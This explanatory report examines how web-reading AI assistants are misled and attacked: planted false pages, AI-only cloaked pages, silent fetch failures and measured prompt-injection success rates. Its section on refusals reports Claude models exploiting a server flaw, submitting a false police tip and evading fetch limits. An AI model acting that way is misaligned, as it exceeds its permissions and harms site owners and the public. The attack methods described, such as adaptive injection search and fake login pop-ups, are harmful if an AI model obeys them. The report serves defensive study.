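The 31 percent includes answers that only listed the page as a source and answers that warned about it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 contained a warning. The other 109, or 22 percent of the 504 answers, did not. Among answers that used or cited a page, 41 percent of those to sceptical questions contained a warning, compared with 16 percent of those to neutral questions. However, a sceptical tone did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

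These rates apply to someone who already has the falsehood in mind. Guerra and colleagues put the planted terms in their questions, assuming that a forum post or a friend had prompted the user to look them up. A resident who asks an ordinary question about bins is much harder to reach this way. The one page tied to a heavily reported story, the Epstein files, appeared in only one of its nine answers, but one page isn't enough evidence that the news coverage was the reason.

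Journalists have seen this happen outside an experiment. In mid-2026, ProPublica reporters investigating a Texas businessman found a website for one of his companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and oil storage at six hubs around the world. The company was legally registered, but almost everything on the site seemed fictional. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, repeated the claims and named the company as a notable winner of an industry award.

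Google replied that its summaries are reliable for the vast majority of searches, but that there may be no high-quality information to match uncommon terms like these, which is a fair description of a data void. Hostinger, the company whose AI website builder had produced the site, took it down. The reporters never learned who had made it or why. ProPublica also mentions a deliberate test by a BBC reporter, who published an article naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT both repeated the claim.

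### Publishing aimed at models

Businesses now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI assistants will use it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but China Media Project (2026) describes a demonstration for China's state broadcaster, CCTV, in which an industry insider used GEO software to promote a smartwatch that didn't exist. The software generated and published specifications, customer reviews and expert opinions for the watch. A popular chatbot was recommending it within hours, and several were three days later.

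No genuine page used the invented watch's name, so the test was as easy as those of Guerra and colleagues. The market for such services is better evidence of a wider problem. Three months of service costs from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) on Chinese shopping sites, and one provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in the past year. It guaranteed a place in the top three recommendations, but nobody seems to have checked whether it delivered this.

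Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites a generative engine optimization (GEO) executive who said that listed companies, their PR firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings releases to shape the AI answers investors see. The executive has a commercial interest in making GEO sound powerful, but companies plausibly do want to influence those answers.

Governments may also plant pages for models to find. Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and others that found Kremlin-linked websites in the answers of several popular chatbots. The study attributed this to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage, rather than to a flood of propaganda. If that is right, publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects would help more than trying to remove every false one.

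### Pages that only the model sees

A site that uses cloaking shows AI visitors a different page from the one people see, so a user who opens the cited page to check it won't see what the model read. Many AI fetch tools state their name with each request, and a server can choose its reply based on that name. Paul's fake coffee shop used this method to show its identity check only to Claude.

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) demonstrates cloaking without any hidden commands. The security company made a website for a fictional designer that showed people an ordinary portfolio but gave AI tools a profile describing her as a saboteur and listing invented failures. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the hostile profile.

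In a second test, SPLX asked Atlas to score five fictional job candidates. One candidate's page showed AI visitors a résumé with grander titles and more achievements than the one people saw. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave Atlas the résumés people saw, as local files, she scored 26 and came last. The danger is that a recruiter who checked the page would find nothing wrong with it. The test is not evidence of a special weakness in how models judge candidates, since an inflated résumé would impress a recruiter too.

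Suppose a site lists garden waste collection as free when an AI visits and as £52 when anyone else does. A resident who receives a bill opens the cited page, sees £52 and concludes that the assistant misread it. The developer checks the page and concludes the same. Older forms of cloaking deceived search engines, but users who clicked through saw the deceptive page, whereas here only the model sees it.

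*A Whole New World* (2025) describes a more dangerous combination, in which the page served to the AI looks the same as the public page but also contains hidden instructions. Security scanners that present themselves as ordinary browsers would receive the clean copy.

Cloaking aimed at AI fetchers, in which a site sends them a different page from the one people see, seems to be rare so far. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to an ordinary browser and to software that gave the name of an AI fetcher. About 5 percent of sites sent an altered page when the software used ChatGPT's name. Most of these differences had nothing to do with AI, since 2.9 percent of sites also sent an altered page to an unknown bot. Only four sites sent AI visitors text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. The researchers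 couldn't send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses, so they could have missed sites that check addresses before cloaking.

Three of the four sites hosted harmless documentation. The fourth was a major news publisher that showed AI visitors a bank's sponsored text, and the details match *Time* magazine. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that Ally Bank was among the first buyers. The ads are written as questions and answers, and the advertising company Mobian later asks AI search engines the same questions to measure the ads' effect. Each ad is labeled "sponsored content", but the label is in the copy the model reads, so a person learns of the sponsorship only if the model mentions it. Vincent Schmalbach, the developer who discovered these pages, wrote that *Time*'s human readers "have no idea it exists", according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads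 may be marketing’s next frontier*.

Chen and colleagues recommend that an AI service also fetch the page as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the service's own copy. Rotating headlines and advertisements also change pages between visits, so a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of sites. They reduced this to 0.9 percent by fetching each page several times as a browser and allowing for its normal variation. This method still caught 97 percent of the changes they planted in a test.

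The method would probably miss a changed price, however. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and calculates what share of the runs differ. A page of 500 words has 496 runs, and changing one word affects at most five of them. The two versions then share 491 of 501 total runs, a difference of about 2 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold. A second test looks for new sentences, but it ignores those that mostly match the original. A developer who cares about one figure should compare that figure directly.

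### Ranking sources by reputation

Preferring established sites is the most obvious defence against false pages, and Guerra and colleagues' results suggest that search engines already do this to some extent. Pages on obscure new sites never appeared, but the same preference helped pages on the older site, which appeared in more than half of the answers. An attacker can get this advantage by buying an old domain, and an advertiser can get it by renting space on a trusted one, as *Time*'s customers do.

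Judging the page itself is no safer. In a separate analysis, Guerra and colleagues examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited when it answered difficult research questions. Pages with technical terms, statistics and references to other sources did better. Pages with a named author and clear contact details were slightly less likely to be retrieved. These are only correlations, and adding the favoured features to the planted pages made no detectable difference. Still, anyone can invent a statistic, so a system that rewarded these features would be easy to fool.

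A better rule is to ask who has authority over the fact. The council sets the garden waste charge, so its website is a better source for it than a national newspaper. This works only if the assistant knows which website belongs to the council. A company's own site is normally the best source for the names of its directors, but in the Brownsville case the site that appeared to be the company's was the fake one.

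### Asking for agreement

Requiring several sources to agree works well if they are independent. If each of three independent sources has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, that chance is still one in ten. If one person wrote all three, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The smartwatch's reviews and expert opinions agreed because the same software had produced them.

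Honest people can also make a falsehood look better supported. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two fake papers about bixonimania, an invented eye condition. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT soon treated it as real, although at least one of the papers said outright that it was made up. Some scientists then cited the papers, apparently without reading them. A system that counted sources would have treated those citations as confirmation.

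It isn't clear how much those answers drew on web searches rather than training data. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Futurism reports that ChatGPT had recently told *Nature* the condition was probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real.

An assistant should count independent sources, treating pages that share wording, a named expert or an unusual figure as one. This would catch crude copies, but a language model can easily rewrite one story in a hundred ways. Agreement between pages is more useful when the search also returns a source that the attacker doesn't control, like the real DeBank site in Zscaler's test.

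For many ordinary questions, only one good page exists. If the council's assistant required two sources, it would either refuse to give the garden waste charge or look for confirmation on a local news site that might have last year's figure. Counting sources also can't distinguish that one good page from a false page in a data void. The assistant can't resolve this by searching more, but it can tell the user that the answer comes from one page and name the site's owner, if it has a reliable record of who that is.

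### Dates and citations

Asking the assistant to cite its sources and their dates helps with stale information. A resident who sees that the fee page dates from last March has a reason to check it. It does much less against deliberate falsehoods. Of the 156 answers in which a planted page appeared, 144 cited it with a link, so nearly all of the misleading answers came with a genuine citation. (Invented citations, which can follow a failed fetch, are a separate problem.)

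A page's author can also put any date on it. Guerra and colleagues gave their false news pages an author, a place and a plausible date, and these pages succeeded more often than any other kind. They suspect it helped that the pages were recent and tied to a real event. Preferring the newest source could therefore make an assistant easier to mislead just after an event, when few accurate reports exist.

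Records that the page's author doesn't control are more useful. ProPublica's reporters exposed the Brownsville site by calling its phone numbers, searching for its executives and looking up its domain registration, which showed that the site was new that year. A fetch tool could look up the registration date automatically and pass it to the model along with the page. That would have cast doubt on a supposed global oil company with a website a few months old, but it wouldn't have helped with a false page on a site that had existed for six years.

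## What happens when a fetch fails or is refused

If a model can't open the council's page, it may give a resident an outdated charge from its training data. A clear error from the fetch tool gives the model a reason to say that it hasn't seen the page, but the AWS sample rarely returns one.

### How the AWS sample reports a failure

When a fetch works, the sample's page reader returns the text of the page. The table shows what happens when it doesn't, based on reading the code published by build-on-aws without running it.

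| What went wrong | What the function returns | What the model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The site's name can't be looked up | "Failed to retrieve content" | Something failed |
| The site blocks automated visitors | "Failed to retrieve content" | Something failed, but not that a retry is pointless |
| The page doesn't exist | "Failed to retrieve content" | Something failed, but not that the address is wrong |
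| The site has a rate limit, and the function has exceeded it | "Failed to retrieve content" | Something failed, but not that waiting would help |
| The page has moved, and the site redirects visitors | "Failed to retrieve content" | Something failed, but not that the page has a new address |
| The server accepts the request and never answers | Nothing, because Lambda stops the function after a minute | At most, that the tool failed |
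| The page needs JavaScript | A few words, such as the page's title, or no text at all | The page exists and has almost nothing on it |

Every reply in the table has the status code 200. The agent's tool description defines this code as "Successfully scraped content from the URL", which contradicts the error string. The function returns 404, the usual code for a missing page, only when the agent calls it with an unrecognised path.

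When a site blocks the function or a page is missing, Python supplies the specific cause. The function writes this cause to its log, where a developer can read it, but returns only the general error string to the model.

The error string can also be misleading. The function assumes that every page uses UTF-8, the most common text encoding on the web. In some older encodings, the pound sign is a byte that is invalid on its own in UTF-8. A council page in one of these encodings would arrive intact and then fail to decode because of the "£" in front of the price. Most PDFs, including the council's new fee schedule, would fail for a similar reason. In both cases the model could reasonably conclude that the site was down.

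The function treats a page that needs JavaScript as a successful fetch, even when the content is missing. The model receives only the title "Garden waste collection" and might tell the resident that the council doesn't publish a charge. The sample's search function handles a completely empty page better, by marking it as a failed fetch. But if Google refuses the search, that function returns an empty list with a success code, as it would if Google had found nothing.

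The agent's instructions require the model to give a yes/no answer, and to "answer false" if it can't determine a response. A resident who asks whether garden waste collection is free could get "false" because the page didn't load, and take that as a no. According to the README, the agent may also make things up when it can't access a page or the page has a redirect. Returning the cause of the failure would be a simple way to reduce that risk.

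### Timeouts and retries

The sample sets no time limit on its requests, so a stalled server holds up the function until Lambda stops it. The problem is worse in the search function, which opens its results one after another and returns them all together. If the third page stalls, the model never receives the two pages the function has already read.

Python lets a developer set a time limit with one extra argument, but it applies to each wait for data, not the whole download. A server can therefore keep the connection open by sending a few bytes at a time. A tool that opens arbitrary pages also needs a limit on the total time, which would stop a fetch of the endless page that Google found in its survey.

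Retrying is the usual remedy for a temporary failure, and it matters more when a task needs several pages. Suppose the resident wants to compare the council's charge with those of seven neighbouring councils, which takes eight fetches. If each fetch succeeds 97 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.97⁸, or about 78 percent, so more than one comparison in five would be incomplete.

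If the tool retries each failed fetch once, it misses a page only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.03² = 0.0009. The chance of getting all eight pages rises to 0.9991⁸, or about 99 percent. The retries add few requests, raising the average from 8 to 8.24.

Those figures assume that a second attempt succeeds or fails independently of the first. A retry one second later doesn't help if the server is down for ten minutes, and no retry helps if the site blocks the tool. The table shows how the benefit of retrying shrinks as blocks account for a larger share of the failures.

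| Cause of the 3 percent of failures | All eight succeed, no retries | All eight succeed, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| All temporary and independent | 78% | 99% |
| Half temporary, half blocks | 78% | 88% |
| All blocks | 78% | 78% |

Retries also send more traffic to a server that may already be overloaded. If a site is failing every request and each visitor's software retries three times, the site gets four times its normal traffic. Two parts of a system can also retry independently. If the fetch tool makes four attempts per call and the model calls it four times, the site receives 16 requests for one page.

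Developers normally reduce this load by making programs wait longer before each retry and adding a random delay, so that thousands of them don't retry at once. A site with a rate limit often specifies how long to wait, but the AWS sample doesn't pass that on. An immediate retry is likely to fail and may count towards the limit.

Handling retries in the fetch tool's code saves model tokens, because the application has to send the model the whole conversation again each time the model retries. The code can also limit the number of attempts.

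### Why sites refuse

Refusals are common enough that a developer should plan for them. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small tests with Claude Code in September. Most of the failures occurred before Claude received any of the page.

Claude Code checks a site's name against Anthropic's blocklist, and it refused Reddit and the BBC before sending them a request. Other refusals came from the sites themselves. CNN returned an error code to Claude but a normal page to an ordinary request. Booking.com came back blank, and a direct request showed that its firewall was sending a bot test instead of the page. Skyscanner, which needs JavaScript, returned only a heading and an otherwise empty page.

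Saxton also read the robots.txt files of 35 sites, mostly British. Eleven, including *The Guardian* and the *Telegraph*, blocked the bot that fetches pages for Claude's users, and four more had a rule for all bots. GOV.UK had no rule naming Claude. Saxton picked the sites by hand, so the proportions don't describe the whole web. But an assistant that relies on British newspapers to confirm a council's announcement could often be refused access.

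The source of a refusal affects what the assistant should tell the user. The BBC's file blocked only Anthropic's training bot, and the refusal came from Anthropic's list, so an assistant that reported "the BBC doesn't allow me to read this" would have been wrong.

A successful fetch can lose information too. Claude Code usually has a separate model read the page and return only an answer to a specific question. According to its documentation, something may be missing from the result because the question didn't ask about it. For example, if the question is when garden waste is collected, the answer may omit the collection charge even though the page gives it.

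### Visible errors and silent ones

A silent tool error is a wrong result that arrives in the expected format with no error message. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes out-of-date values in its definition, so a fetch that returns a saved copy of last year's fee page would count.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies of how models respond to tool errors. The researchers gave models a deliberately faulty calculator and also tested them on planning tasks for a simulated robot. The models often accepted wrong results, but a short warning that the tool might be wrong helped them notice the errors.

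Later tests introduced the errors partway through longer tasks. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system and a travel-booking service. In most trials, software between the model and its tools was set to introduce one fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error. The fourth kind let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or removing an item from a list.

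Another model then read what the agent wrote after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model wasn't given information about whether there had been a fault, and its judgments matched a human reader's in 86 percent of the cases both assessed.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
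| A timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| An error for a missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| An error for a renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |

In the first row, agents often reported problems even though the call had worked. If just as many in the other trials would have reported a problem anyway, the 58.8 percent overstates how many noticed the wrong value. Removing this background rate leaves about 44 percent for wrong values and 88 percent for explicit errors.

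Agents couldn't be expected to catch every wrong value. Some were clearly impossible, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. But if a tool changed the council's £52 charge to £70, even a careful human reader with no other source would probably accept it. The test may also understate how often agents noticed problems, because it counted a problem as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

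Kraishan also tried a simple remedy, an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. It did not improve detection in the two Claude models that received it, which caught 60.6 percent of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6 percent with it. Kraishan suggests that the warning used by Sun and colleagues may have worked because their models were judging a single result without also having to follow a plan.

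Models that reason at length before acting did not do better either. They noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults than versions from the same family that don't, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups completed the tasks about equally well. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, and all six are now well behind the best available. The gap between visible and silent errors is better supported, since Kraishan cites another test, ToolMaze, in which agents also recovered least often from silent failures.

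Of the faults Kraishan tested, only a missing tool clearly made the outcome worse. Kraishan compared the final state of each environment, such as its files and bookings, with the state after a run without faults. Two fault-free runs matched only 63 percent of the time, so that was the baseline. After a timeout or a wrong value, about 60 percent of runs matched, which is within normal variation. With a missing tool, 40 percent matched.

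That result is less reassuring for an assistant that reads web pages. A wrong price doesn't change the council's records, but it does appear in the resident's answer, and the comparison didn't measure errors in answers.

After a timeout, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21 percent of trials, but did so with identical arguments in only 1 percent. They were usually varying the arguments, which is sensible if a parameter has been renamed but wasteful if a website has blocked the tool.

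Training can improve how agents respond to explicit errors. Kraishan reports that PALADIN, a 2025 project that trained agents on examples of failed tool calls, raised their recovery rate from 24 to 90 percent. Silent errors are harder to train for, because the agent must first detect that the returned value is wrong.

Ordinary code can catch some failures before the model reads the result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a detector that checks each result against rules for what the tool should return, using faults copied from real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers in named fields, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. Most web pages are text, so this kind of check would help more with a weather service than with a council's fee page.

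The same detector flagged 0.8 percent of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. Some of the flagged responses were marked as successful but contained an HTTP error, which is also how the AWS sample reports a failure. The detector also flagged 1.4 percent of results in test workflows that had no faults, so the 0.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often tools fail.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) argues that a silent failure can arise anywhere between the agent and the tool, including in the code that connects them. In the AWS sample, for example, when Google refuses a search, it does so explicitly, but the function turns the refusal into an empty list. A developer can fix that without improving the model.

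### Wrong sources in published answers

The user of a finished product usually sees only the answer and its citations. If a price is wrong, the assistant may have failed to open the page and relied on its training data, or it may have opened the page and misread it. These problems need different fixes, since better error messages help only when the page fails to open.

The newest large test of sourcing comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, it covered 2,709 answers to news questions in 14 languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU (2025) reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies,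 including invented details and outdated information.

Assistants have improved. The EBU and BBC compared the BBC's own results with those from an earlier study and found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 percent. The test is more than a year old, so the current share may well be lower.

These totals don't show how many errors followed a failed fetch. However, a guide the EBU and BBC published with the study lists invented links and false claims about whether a source is available as separate kinds of error. An invented link is fairly good evidence of failed access, because an assistant that had opened the page would have its real address. A wrong figure with a working link suggests misreading, but the assistant might have read only a search snippet. Outdated information could come from a failed fetch, a saved copy or an old page that the assistant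 read correctly.

A developer can tell these cases apart from the fetch tool's records. If the assistant cites the council's page but the tool never received it, the problem was access. If the tool received the page but the assistant's price isn't in the text, the model misread the page or took the price from somewhere else. If the price is in the text but wrong, the page is out of date or false.

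Saxton recommends having the model give the exact sentence behind every figure, then using code to check that the sentence appears in the fetched text. This catches invented quotations with little effort, but it can't catch a real sentence that the model has misunderstood. For example, the model might quote last year's charge as the current one because it overlooked the heading.

### When a model works around a refusal

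A model that recognises a refusal may still try to get past it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that did this on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the fetch tool's limits.

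Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The server case began with an ordinary failure, when the model couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

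The police tip had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form about an unsolved murder with invented information. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

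Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The report is therefore good evidence that capable models sometimes bypass a refusal, but it doesn't show how often. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works reliably. The new tools blocked all the cases in the report, but blocking known workarounds is easier than blocking new ones.

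A failed fetch is riskier when the model has other ways to reach the web. Saxton recounts a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which Claude Code was asked to summarise a website. The normal fetch failed, so the model downloaded the page with a command-line program and was then tricked into running an attacker's code. The attack worked up to 80 percent of the time in a small number of trials. The normal fetch would have passed the page to a separate model first, so the command-line download removed a layer of protection. A hostile site could trigger that download by refusing the normal fetch. The council's assistant could do much less harm because it has only a page reader and a search function.

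If the council's page is unavailable, a model can reasonably search for a public notice of the new charges, as long as it names the source. This is different from using another tool or a disguised address to get a page that the site refused to provide. The AWS sample blurs this distinction because it labels each request as coming from a browser, so a site that wants to refuse AI visitors may not recognise it.

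### An error message the model can use

A useful error message gives the model the cause of the failure, tells it whether to retry and specifies what the user needs to know. If the council's site blocked the fetch tool, the tool could return something like this:

```
Result: no page text received
Page: the council's garden waste page
Cause: the site refused automated access (code 403)
Retry: no
Other routes: do not use another tool or address to get this page.
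  You may search for other public sources.
Tell the user: you could not open the council's page and have not
  confirmed this year's charge. Give them the link to check.
  If you give a price from elsewhere, name its source and date.
```

For a rate limit, the tool would report a different cause and give the waiting time in the retry line. For a page that needs JavaScript, it could report that it received a large file with almost no readable text, and that the charge might still be on the page. A simple length check would catch most of these pages but would also flag some that are just short.

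The tool's code should build the error message from fixed phrases and leave out the text of the site's error page, which could contain planted instructions.

Models will probably detect a message like this, since Kraishan's agents detected about nine in ten explicit errors. But they may not always follow it, and could still present last year's price as current. The application can guard against this by checking the fetch tool's records and displaying "The assistant could not open the council's page" above the answer, whatever the model writes.

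## How often models obey hostile pages under deliberate attack

The planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues took from real web pages worked in about 1.6 percent of trials, but few had been tuned to a particular model. A determined attacker tries many versions and keeps the ones that work. Developers and security companies simulate such attacks, and their results depend heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's tests of one recent Claude model, attacks succeeded in fewer than one in a thousand attempts when the model was operating a desktop computer, and in more than half of attempts when it was writing code.

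### How a test works

The tester gives the model an ordinary task and plants an instruction in something it will read while doing the task. For the council's assistant, the task might be to find this year's garden waste charge, and the planted instruction might be to send the resident's name to another site. The attacker gets a fixed number of tries. After each one, a program or a second model checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. The attack success rate is the share of tries in which they did.

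A good test also measures how often the model still completes the user's task, because an assistant that refused to read any web page would get a perfect security score but fail every task that requires reading one.

Testers may count successes by attempt or by scenario. If an attacker tries each of 100 scenarios ten times and succeeds ten times in all, 1 percent of attempts succeed. The share of scenarios with at least one success could be anywhere from 1 percent, if all ten successes come from the same scenario, to 10 percent, if each comes from a different one.

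The attacker's method matters even more. Testing with a fixed list of known attacks takes little effort and makes models easy to compare, but a model can learn to recognise those attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it succeeds. Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks defeated published defences that had looked strong against fixed lists.

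### Figures from the developers

Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the setting and number of tries for each test. The figures below describe a recent model but not the newest, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November.

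The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the other tests. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Setting | Scenarios | Injection safeguards off | Injection safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 110 | 2.64% (10 scenarios) | 0% (0 scenarios) |
| Operating a desktop | 14 | 0.07% (2 scenarios) | 0.07% (2 scenarios) |
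| Coding, older attacker | 40 | 9.26% (31 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 scenarios) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 56.87% (38 scenarios) | 12.80% (36 scenarios) |

The safeguards in the last column include probes, which scan tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test also used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran that test in its Claude Cowork product, where the probes are always on, so no Cowork user would face the 2.64 percent rate.

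The browser result with safeguards is impressive, but zero successes in 1,100 attempts doesn't show that the true success rate is zero, because the attempts covered only 110 scenarios. If 2.7 percent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would include no vulnerable ones about one time in 20. Anthropic's testers also reused attacks they had built against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The card omits the number of ordinary tasks that Claude still completed, so a reader can't tell how much useful work auto mode blocked along with the attacks.

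The coding results are explained by a filter in Fable 5.1 that hands requests that seem to involve hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, about 64 percent of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through those requests, and none came through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The hacking filter seems to have made the system more vulnerable to hostile pages, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

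That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all the attacks without the filter. The filter presumably diverts requests whose planted text looks most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 may never have received the most aggressive attacks.

Anthropic's card also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside company that runs public competitions to attack AI models. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios covering coding, other tools and desktop use. With Anthropic's ordinary filters on and its injection safeguards off, an attacker had a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one try and a 1.0 percent chance in 15. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, the chance in 15 tries was 9.2 percent. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra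 safeguards.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models or copies of itself. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 percent of the time against its sister models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September, so these rates don't describe the company's newest models.

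Sol's 3.77 percent and Fable 5.1's 2.64 percent don't show which model resists attacks better, because the two companies used different tasks, attackers and definitions of success. The gap between Sol's own two figures is more informative. An instruction was about 75 times as likely to succeed when it came through a tool, which is how a hostile web page reaches a model.

### What repetition does to a low rate

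A low success rate still gives an attacker good odds if they can keep trying. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 percent success rate and 100 tries, that is about 63 percent.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
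| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

To limit an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries to 1 percent, a developer would need to reduce the attack's success rate per try to about one in 100,000.

The attacker doesn't have to make each try by hand. If 1,000 residents ask about garden waste and the assistant reads the same hostile page for each of them, the attacker gets 1,000 tries. Anthropic makes the same point about a hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes.

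The formula assumes that the tries are independent, and they often aren't. In Fable 5.1's browser test, for example, if every try had carried the same independent 2.64 percent risk, at least one of the ten tries would have succeeded in about 26 of the 110 scenarios (1 − 0.9736¹⁰, or 23.5 percent). Attacks actually succeeded in only 10 scenarios, about three times each on average.

Results for an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, deviated even further from the formula. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on it in a desktop setting succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single try and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6 percent and 200 would have made success practically certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

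The number of people a hostile page harms depends on how success is spread across pages as well as on the average success rate. Suppose hostile pages succeed in 1 percent of readings on average. If every reading carries the same risk, a page that the assistant reads for 1,000 residents will succeed against about ten of them. If instead one hostile page in 100 works every time and the other 99 never work, the average is still 1 percent, but each page succeeds against either all 1,000 residents or none.

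An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on the next try, so the formula understates their chances. But a developer may notice repeated attempts and block the site or improve the defence.

### Attackers that learn from failure

*MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, presents a system from Northeastern University and Mozilla that looks for injection attacks on web agents without human help. In earlier work, researchers had often chosen the page, positioned the planted text and written the instruction by hand.

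MUZZLE first records which parts of each page influence the agent during an ordinary task. It ranks those parts as places for an attack, then writes an instruction to suit the page and the agent's recorded reasoning. It runs the whole task again with the instruction in place, and another model judges whether the attack worked. If the attack failed, MUZZLE uses the record of the failure to revise the wording or try another place.

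The tests ran in a simulated web of linked applications, so no real user was at risk. Syros and colleagues tested two agent designs and three language models on four applications, with ten attack goals. MUZZLE found 44 attacks. In three of them, text in one application made the agent do something harmful in another, and one was a phishing scheme designed for agents. The number of attacks found doesn't measure how often a given agent would obey, but it does show that finding new attacks no longer takes much skilled labour.

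MUZZLE's attacker needs a private copy of the agent to practise on and must be able to read the messages between the agent and its model. Anyone can do this with an agent that runs on their own computer. Using a finished attack requires no special access, because an ordinary user can put the attack text in a comment or profile.

Some attacks succeed without asking the model to do anything obviously wrong. For *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied real web pages and added a pop-up suggesting that visitors had to log in to continue. They didn't tailor the pop-up to the agent's task or design. On average, the attack got agents to enter private details on a fake login page in 86 percent of trials across different models and 79 percent across different agent designs.

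Logging in is a normal part of using the web, as the false identity check on Paul's coffee shop site appeared to be. The trials favoured the attacker because the agents were already on the false page and had the user's details to enter. But the high rate suggests that agents are poor at judging whether a task needs a login.

### Detectors on realistic pages

Some developers, including Anthropic with its probes, add a detector, a separate model that looks for planted instructions before the main model acts on a page. Tests that use short, blatant attacks can easily overstate how well a detector works, because those attacks are much easier to spot than a sentence in the middle of a long page.

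Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *BrowseSafe*. They used 100,000 anonymised results from a browser agent with millions of users to work out what real pages look like. They then generated 14,719 sample pages, 11,039 for training detectors and 3,680 for testing them. The attacks come in 11 types and are placed in nine ways. Some are in hidden parts of the page, while others are in visible paragraphs that a language model rewrote to match the page's subject.

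Both the hostile and the harmless pages contain distractors, harmless text that resembles an attack. A detector that only looks for suspicious words will therefore raise false alarms.

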